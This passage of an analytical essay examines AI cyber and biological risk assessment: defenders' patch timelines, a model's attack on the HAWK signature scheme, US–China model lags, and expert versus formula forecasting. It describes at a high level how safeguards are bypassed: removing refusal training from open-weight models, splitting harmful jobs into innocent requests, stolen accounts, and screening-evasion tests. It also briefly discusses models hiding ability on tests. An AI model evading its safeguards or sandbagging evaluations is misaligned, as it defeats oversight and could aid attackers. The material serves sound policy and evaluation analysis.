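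Attackers' speed is easier to track than defenders'. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. To forecast harm from such a trend, an assessor would also need similar figures for how quickly different kinds of organisation repair their systems.

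### The rush to patch

Governments and companies spent much of 2026 preparing for faster attacks. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that on 1 May Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expect a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates as AI helps skilled people find old flaws. Computer Weekly quoted Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who expected a "forced correction" of weaknesses that had built up in all kinds of software.

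Few organisations can install every update at once. The NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet, and to secure the outer edge of their networks before moving inwards. It told those that couldn't install every update to prioritise external systems and critical security equipment, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. In June, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) also recommended better ways to detect and contain intruders. That is sensible if some exploits will arrive before the fixes, since a company can be exposed for 18 days and still lose little if it notices an intruder in the first hour.

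OpenAI's *Daybreak* points out that a report of a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed the problem, written and tested a fix, and helped users to install it. Suppose the 45 days in the example consist of 5 days to confirm the flaw, 10 to write and test the fix, and 30 for companies to install it. Even if a model did the first two steps instantly, companies would still take 30 days to install the fix. Companies also have good reasons to test updates before installing them, because a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers just as an attack can.

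OpenAI is fairly optimistic about the defenders' position, at least for a while. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* argues that defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code and use frontier models before attackers get equally good open-weight ones. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case for urgent action in *The Defender’s Window*, writing that organisations needed to improve their security "with unprecedented speed". OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to use, but the argument is plausible. It depends on defenders improving their security during the head start, and the slowest companies may also be the last to adopt AI for security.

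### HAWK and the cryptography findings

Defenders can respond quickly when nobody depends on the system under attack. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which show that a message or a piece of software comes from its stated source. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

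Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break it. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would divide an attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The attack on HAWK was a major success by the standards of an attack benchmark, but it put no one in danger because nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers had no users to warn or software to update.

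A similar attack on a scheme in everyday use would be far more serious. Researchers found a major weakness in SHA-1, an older component of many digital signatures, in 2005, but the main web browsers did not stop accepting it in websites' security certificates until 2017. An assessor who knew only how good the attack was could not tell whether defenders would take one day or twelve years to respond.

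In later cases, the first response was to keep the findings secret. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found further cryptographic weaknesses, which the companies said posed no immediate threat to the public. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

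Keeping a weakness secret can delay a working exploit, but it also keeps most defenders from starting repairs. Secrecy therefore helps only if the few people who know about the weakness use the extra time to prepare a replacement. Someone else may also find the weakness independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

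### Slower defence in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Defence against a new disease takes much longer, because people have to develop vaccines and drugs, test them for safety, manufacture them and get them to patients. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Those 11 months were a record, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose.

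Early detection is therefore especially valuable. If cases double every week, health officials who spot an outbreak two weeks sooner will face a quarter as many cases. AI can shorten only some of the delays, however. A model may generate a vaccine candidate within hours, but researchers still have to wait during a trial to see whether volunteers fall ill.

Because the response is slow, much of the defence has to come before an attack. One safeguard is to screen orders for genetic material to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong buyers. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's models on ways of evading this screening, using versions without their usual refusals. According to OpenAI, Astra averaged 0.728 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.726. Astra also gave the first answer to receive full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan in that answer would be efficient and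 reliable, so they could not say whether it would work in practice.

Developers can also make the model itself less useful to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. For open-weight models, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

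Other things being equal, a high attack score is more worrying in biology than in computing, because an assessor can't count on a quick repair after the harm begins. The score is still an incomplete assessment, since screening, surveillance and the difficulty of laboratory work can all stop an attack.

### Whether to assume that there is no defence

Given how little anyone knows about defenders, evaluators might leave them out and treat every target as undefended. This makes the tests cheaper and easier to repeat, and it stops anyone from making a model look safe by assuming very competent defenders. A model that fails against an undefended network will almost certainly fail against the same network when it is defended, so a low score is strong grounds for reassurance, as long as the testers worked hard to elicit the model's capabilities.

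Evaluators already do something like this with developers' own safeguards. In the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have safeguards on, and the public version of Astra refused to write exploits when OpenAI launched it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in the test results therefore overstates the gap in what an ordinary criminal could get the models to do.

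The assumption becomes much less useful once models start to pass the tests. AISI has warned that environments without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. If two models both finish The Last Ones every time, an evaluator can't tell from those results which of them could get past a security team.

Leaving out the defenders also doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, because a better harness or more computing time might reveal more. An undefended test can therefore understate a model's skill while overstating how easily that skill leads to harm, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

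A cautious decision can also leave people less safe if it takes a useful tool away from defenders. Suppose that releasing a model would lead to the 18 days of exposure in the earlier example, with exploits on day 2 and fixes on day 20. If the developer withholds it, attackers use a weaker model and need 10 days. If defenders need 45 days to produce a fix without the withheld model, they are exposed for 35 days, which is worse than if it had been released. But if they need only 25 days, they are exposed for 15, and withholding the model was the right decision. The developer can't tell which case applies from a test without defenders.

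Evaluators can sensibly begin with an undefended test and stop there if a well-elicited model fails badly. If the model succeeds, they should test it again against defences like those of the likely targets, and publish what the defenders knew, what they were allowed to do and how much disruption they caused. For a small firm whose alert system is no better than the one that missed AISI's agents, the undefended score may be about right. For a bank with a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps, that score would be about five times too high.

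## Comparing sides that differ in aims, costs and timing

Defenders seldom need the same equipment as attackers, but military planners have often bought it anyway. Marshall observed in 1966 that planners tended to respond to an opponent's bombers by ordering more bombers instead of better air defences, and to missile defences by deploying their own. He called this the "symmetry syndrome" and admitted that he was exaggerating the tendency. He thought the Pentagon had begun to break it under Robert McNamara, then defense secretary.

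Choosing between bombers and air defences would have required planners to estimate how a war would go, and those estimates were unreliable. Keeping forces in proportion to the enemy's let planners avoid this calculation, and left senior officers free to concentrate on keeping their organisations funded and staffed in peacetime.

The habit also led negotiators to treat matching forces as equal. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, Western delegates wanted warning of missile and bomber launches. Soviet delegates argued that nobody could launch a surprise attack without first moving ground forces forward, so inspectors needed to watch only a narrow zone in central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other. Marshall thought the West could have offered a trade, in which the Soviets watched Western ground forces and the West watched Soviet missiles, but nobody proposed it. Such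 a trade works only because the two sides worry about different things, so a negotiator has to look for that difference first.

### One scale for every model

An index that ranks every AI model on one scale is a reasonable way to find out which model solves more test tasks, but a poor way to compare threats. A hacker's model has to get past the target's software and security staff, not another model. A government that sees its best model fall behind on the index may decide it needs a better one, when it would gain more from securing its hospitals' networks. Two models with the same score may also look equally dangerous, even if anyone can download one of them and the other's developer can cut off a suspicious customer.

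Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, applies a similar argument to Chinese models. He wants American officials to ask what these models can do, because one that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American model were better. In his view, policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. In practice, his approach mostly agrees with Marshall's claim that power is always relative, although Remler calls it "absolute", because running a cyber campaign means getting past somebody's defences.

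### Two theories of the race with China

The best Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones on CAISI's tests in April 2026. How much that gap matters depends on what the two countries are trying to do. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage. It describes China as betting more on spreading cheap, adequate models through its own economy and foreign markets, and on building AI into physical products.

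In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that China was racing to do several things at once: make models cheaper to run, get people to adopt them, put AI into robots and vehicles, and make its own chips. He reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

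American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Americans judge the AI race by their own preferred measures, such as benchmarks and the size of data centres. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 instead calls for "deep integration" of AI with six areas of the economy and society, reaching 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Another Chinese plan aims for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. These targets are also tallies, and a local official could probably meet some of them with software that hardly anyone uses. Xi Jinping complained in July 2025 that every province seemed to be rushing into AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

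| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, April 2026 | About 8 months ahead | About 8 months behind |
| Share of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Company spending plans | $650 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 4,670 terawatt-hours | 10,707 terawatt-hours |
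| Downloads from Hugging Face | Behind | Ahead |

Every row needs some correction. The shares of computing power that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in November show where the chips went, but Chinese companies also use data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. China's extra electricity is of limited use for AI without advanced chips. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since millions of people can use a closed model without downloading it. Chan also notes that American companies earn far more from their models.

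The case for the frontier depends partly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts at almost everything. Many American developers expect progress to speed up sharply after AGI, which could give the first country to develop it a decisive economic and military lead. If so, adoption figures from 2026 will hardly matter. Chan agrees that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing power and a race to AGI.

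A more ordinary argument for using frontier models is that small differences in reliability multiply over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 12% of the time. JPMorganChase expects a much cheaper model that is 90% as capable to win most customers. That seems right for answering simple questions, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, but the prediction seems less likely to hold for long tasks.

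The cheaper model can make up some of that difference through repetition. If it costs a tenth as much, the user gets ten attempts for the price of one, and at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 73% of the time. This helps only if the user can recognise a success and the failures do no harm, as when a hacker tests attacks on a private copy of a program.

The two countries are less different than these theories suggest. The heads of the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) say they are pursuing AGI, and Chan regards the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars. American Affairs doubts that Beijing has settled on a single approach. An analyst who assumed it had would risk repeating the mistake of treating the Soviet arsenal as the product of a master plan.

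JPMorganChase concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, though a narrower and more fragile one than most people think. For dangerous capabilities, it is more useful to know which measure bears on which harm than to know who leads overall. The capability of the most advanced models largely determines when a new kind of attack first becomes possible, while price and how models are released have more effect on how many people can carry it out later.

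### How much cheaper the Chinese models are

Even a price comparison depends on which models the analyst chooses. To choose a US model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text). This left only GPT-5.4 mini, which had an overall rating of 749 to DeepSeek's 800. CAISI then compared what each model cost on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

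Part of the range probably comes from how the two companies charge. These were their prices per million tokens:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A task with a million tokens of new input and 100,000 of output would cost $2.09 with DeepSeek and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 90% of the input were repeated, as often happens when an agent works through a long job, DeepSeek would be slightly cheaper, at $0.54 against $0.59. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, which can change which one is cheaper.

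AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a far bigger cost difference because it compared open models with older closed models of similar hacking skill. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI had excluded such expensive models from the start. Its comparison is more useful to a business looking for a cheap model, while AISI's better shows how the price of a given hacking skill falls after a closed model first reaches it.

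A criminal could also save money by choosing GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 32% on CAISI's hacking benchmark, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek. But OpenAI could see the requests and close the account.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards after an incident or withdraw the model. These controls are imperfect, and criminals have evaded them by stealing other people's accounts. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up most of these controls, because users can run their own copies in private and undo the model's training to refuse.

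CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates that refusal training may be only a small obstacle to misuse, even before anyone removes it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing exploits without an obviously criminal purpose.

Open-weight models have benefits as well as risks. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can change or discontinue the copy it depends on. Safety researchers can study these models' parameters directly. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward, so there is some value in waiting when the risks are unclear.

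Release type can change quickly. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October anyone could download it. An assessor who classed GLM-5.3 as "restricted" in August would have had to revise that within weeks, although the model's scores had not changed.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

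Analysts often express the distance between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since closed models first reached the same level. In May 2026, CAISI published a figure of eight months for Chinese models, the best of which was open-weight. Lee and Barry (2026) published *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* in October. In December, Raschka (2026) put the lag at 93 days, or about three months, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In date order, these estimates make the gap look as if it is closing fast, and a line drawn through them would reach zero in about spring 2027.

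In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line of this kind using a single index. It reached zero on 3 December 2026, the same day on which Raschka found a lag of 93 days. Dborin was not entirely serious. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

The three estimates don't form a trend because they measure different things.

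| Estimate | What it compares | When it measures the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Chinese and American models, five fields | Around the release of DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Open and closed models, cyber only | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 December | 3 months |

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag of open models by several months. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones, so CAISI's two private tests probably lengthened its estimate. The field tested also matters. In May, the same month as CAISI's estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index and found a lag half as long as CAISI's.

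The date of measurement also has a large effect, because a model falls further behind every day after its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put it four or five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, and six or seven months behind in October.

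Suppose open-weight developers release a new best model every three months, and each one is two months behind at release. The lag then grows from two months at each release to five just before the next, and averages three and a half. One researcher could truthfully report a lag of two months and another a lag of five, even if they agreed about every score.

All these estimates can also leave out private models. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true technical lead is probably longer than his figure.

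To find a trend, an assessor has to repeat one measurement over time, as Marshall's office did with force ratios. AISI has done this for cyber, measuring lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two models from 2026. This is reasonable evidence that the cyber gap narrowed, though it rests on few models. But Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to the list in its *Open-weight models*.

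A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for the length of tasks that closed models can do. The leading closed models could therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If closed models' task length began doubling every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

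### The lag as time to prepare

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". OpenAI urged defenders to use this head start before attackers get an equally capable model without effective safeguards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and AISI found the same on its short hacking tasks. These results suggest that defenders had about four months between the two releases to prepare. In that time, a hospital would have had to start using Opus 4.6, search its systems, test the repairs and install them. A hospital that waited for Britain's 1 May warning of a "patch wave" would have had only 46 days.

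Late assessments can waste some of this time. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Remler recommends that the US Commerce Department publish such reports within 72 hours.

The length of the window also depends on the kind of attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on AISI's simulated company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That suggests almost seven months to prepare for a long attack that the model runs by itself, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it uses fewer tests. A skilled criminal who needs help with only one step could still benefit from the model at the earlier date.

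Treating the lag as preparation time can fail in several ways:

- **Defenders may not have the closed model.** Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April, so most companies could not use it to prepare. For them, the useful window began only when they got access to a comparable model.
- **Attackers may already be using the closed model.** Safeguards stop some of them, but others break a harmful job into innocent-looking requests or steal an account. The window is an estimate of when those controls stop mattering, and some attacks will come before then.
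- **The next lag may differ from the last.** AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.
- **Some repairs take longer than the lag.** Four months may be enough to update a hospital's software. It isn't enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, and AISI says that its cyber results support no conclusions about other fields.

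Attackers can also get the information they need from security fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study fixes to the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Months of preparation with an earlier model give defenders little protection, because the attacker learns of the flaw from a fix that users can't yet install. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

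Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the Five Eyes agencies that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious actors. That is a good argument against relying on restricted access for long, but a restriction still has some value because even a four-month delay can help defenders who are ready to use it.

Sources disagree on whether another model had matched Mythos Preview by October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold "by all measures". On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 and Mythos Preview 165, though some of the index's scores are based on only a few tests.

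Earlier in the autumn, Lambert argued that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. A surge of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", and more reported hacks followed. By 30 October he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might have understated the turbulence to come.

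The surge in disclosures is hard to interpret. Defenders disclose flaws to fix them, so a rise may mean they were using the time well. But it also gives every attacker more fixes to study, and Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were already under strain. To find out which effect was larger, an assessor would need to know how many of those flaws attackers exploited before the fixes reached users.

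## Combining the evidence: expert judgement or a formula

By this stage an assessor has test scores, notes on likely attackers, some evidence about defenders and an estimate of how long they have to prepare. The assessor must then combine these into one conclusion. Net assessors do this by judgement, which may be the weakest part of their method. Since the 1920s researchers have compared experts' judgements with simple formulas that use the same facts, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

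### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" for a specialist's informal judgement and "statistical prediction" for a fixed rule built from past cases. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews Meehl's argument and the studies that followed.

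The earliest study Meehl found was about parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age and whether he had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Burgess then compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

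| Forecaster | Correct when predicting that a man would keep parole | Correct when predicting that he would break it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. They also produced an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

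In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 such comparisons. Recht reports that the formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them. The two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in 2006, found that 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the experts.

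Experts therefore did about as well as the formula in roughly half of the comparisons, which is better than summaries of this research often suggest. But they rarely did better than the formula, and when the formula did better, it was often by a wide margin. A formula is also much cheaper than a panel of specialists, which is a good reason to use one when the two perform equally well.

### Why formulas tend to win

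Recht thinks that the formula's advantage follows almost automatically from judging both methods by their average results. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a share q of the prisoners with identical records reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them the same probability p. The average score is

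q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. The best forecast is simply the past rate for people with that record, as long as the rate stays the same. If 30% reoffend, a forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.21. An expert who gives half of these men 10% and the other half 50%, but can't really tell the two halves apart, also averages 30% and scores 0.25. The expert loses because of the inconsistency.

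This argument assumes that the expert knows nothing useful that the formula leaves out. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Recht warns that formulas become outdated. Some medical risk scores stop working well within years but stay in use for decades. A formula fitted to the AI models of 2024 might become outdated even sooner.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a rule that calls every model safe is right 99% of the time. But an assessor can correct for this by choosing a score that penalises a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm. Recht's argument still applies, because it holds for any scoring rule the assessor fixes in advance.

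### Broken legs

Meehl knew that experts sometimes notice facts that a formula leaves out. He imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. Somebody who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and put the chance near zero.

A "broken leg" is a rare fact that settles the case but isn't included in the formula. The engine trouble in the Soviet bombers was one. In an AI evaluation, it might be that a model failed every task because the testing software never delivered its answers.

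But experts see more broken legs than there are. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions, and an expert reverses ten of them. Two of the ten are real broken legs, where the formula is wrong. The formula is right about the other eight 80% of the time, as usual. On average, the expert corrects the two broken legs and 1.6 ordinary mistakes but spoils 6.4 correct predictions, which makes the predictions worse overall.

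Overriding a formula helps on average only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. Meehl proposed keeping a record of what happens when experts say that a case is different. If their overrides do worse than the formula, he thought, everyone should ignore them, however sure the experts feel.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested judgement on questions closer to those of net assessment, such as whether there would be a war in Korea or who would win an election. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions over many years. A 2007 review of Tetlock's book in the *International Journal of Forecasting* gives the total as 82,361. The larger figure probably counts a separate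 probability for each possible answer, since many questions had three.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. A forecaster with that record has an average Brier score of

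0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Someone who answered 50% to every question would get the same score. These experts did know something, because the events they expected happened more often than not, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If they had said 70%, they would have scored 0.21.

Some experts did better than others, and neither qualifications nor access to classified information explained the difference. The worse group, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The better group, the foxes, drew on many kinds of evidence and readily changed their minds. The foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes beat the simple rule, though not by much.

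Bracken describes net assessment as using six perspectives, and he is suspicious of master plans. This sounds similar to the approach of Tetlock's "foxes", the experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory. The similarity is mildly encouraging because foxes forecast better than other experts, but statistical models still outperformed them. Tetlock's experts worked alone, so a well-run group might do better.

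Extrapolation fails when a trend changes, as the trend in AI time horizons seems to have done by early 2026. Gardner and Tetlock make a similar point about more sophisticated formulas, which tend to work well until they suddenly fail. They cite Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed in 1998 despite its mathematical models.

### Team B

The best-known failure of broad judgement about the Soviet Union came from outside Marshall's office. In the mid-1970s a board of presidential advisers believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three panels of outsiders examine the agencies' data. Two panels studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the panel people usually mean by "Team B".

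The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It argued that the agencies relied too much on satellite pictures and other technical data, and too little on Soviet doctrine and history. Net assessors had made a similar complaint. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

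Once the panel had settled on this view of Soviet aims, even missing evidence seemed to support it. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on research into finding submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had not seen it deploy a working system. The panel found this puzzling and suggested that some systems might already be in service. As far as the public record shows, no such system ever seriously endangered American missile submarines.

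The reasoning was poor regardless of the answer. Suppose there was a 20% chance that such a system existed, and that American intelligence would have spotted it 60% of the time. Seeing nothing should have lowered the chance to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If intelligence could not have spotted the system, the chance that it existed should have stayed at 20%. Not finding it should have raised that chance only if a sighting was less likely with a system than without one. An evaluator who takes a model's failure on a test as a sign that it is hiding its ability makes the same mistake, unless there is separate evidence, such as a log in which the model plans to fail.

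The panel also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but fewer than half that number were in service.

### What the Soviet archives showed

Missile accuracy mattered most because it determined whether a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared American estimates with Soviet documents. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance within which half of the warheads land, so a smaller number means greater accuracy.

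| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, before Team B | 470 metres | 650 to 700 metres |
| The same missiles, after Team B | About 400 metres | 650 to 700 metres |
| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | About 350 to 430 metres |

Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres of it. If half of the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos leave about 140 intact. If half land within 375 metres, about 410 survive. American intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles well but misjudged their quality. According to Podvig, the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

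Team B was only partly responsible for this. The agencies had overestimated Soviet accuracy before the panels met, and they later erred partly because they mistook the improved missiles for a new generation. But Team B's challenge moved the estimate further from the truth.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how the panels had worked, without trying to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet aims had "predetermined" the outcome. According to its own report, the panel chose people known for a "more somber view" of the threat. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

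The committee thought much better of the two technical panels, which had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts. One of these, the panel on missile accuracy, may have followed a better procedure, but the estimate still moved in the wrong direction. Nobody could be sure of this until the Soviet documents became available.

Team B still has defenders. Pipes defended it in Commentary's *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), which a senior intelligence official circulated to colleagues as worth reading. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits, and says American analysts still have some of them. It can be true both that the agencies reasoned badly about Soviet thinking and that the panel exaggerated Soviet weapons.

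The episode still reflects partly on net assessment, because Marshall briefed the panel and the panel's emphasis on doctrine, culture and long-term aims resembles what net assessors recommend. The panel did state that its report was not a net assessment, since it ignored American strengths and the Soviet Union's chances of success, and the Senate committee recommended reliable net assessments as part of the remedy.

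### The record of Marshall's office

The political scientist Michael Desch criticises the office in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, published in The National Interest. He argues that Marshall hedged his predictions while consistently favouring preparations to fight a nuclear war. He also objects to the office's secretive dealings with outside contractors. One was the think tank of Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who wrote an admiring book about Marshall. The office reportedly provided about 40% of the think tank's budget, almost $3 million a year.

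This is a serious problem because much of what the public knows about the office comes from people who worked for it. Marshall's former colleagues call themselves graduates of "St. Andrew's Prep", and Schutte, who also admires Marshall, describes them as a small and intensely loyal circle who quietly protect his reputation. Their accounts may be accurate, but they are unlikely to publish a list of his mistakes.

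Krepinevich and Watts think Marshall's most important contribution late in the Cold War may have been his work on the Soviet defence burden, the share of the country's output that went to its armed forces. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8% to 11–13%, and Marshall thought the true share was higher still. A larger burden can be a sign of weakness that doesn't show up in a count of tanks. If a country spends 12 out of an output of 100 on its forces, the burden is 12%. If the same forces really cost 15 and the output is only 60, the burden is 25%, and the country will find it much harder to keep up.

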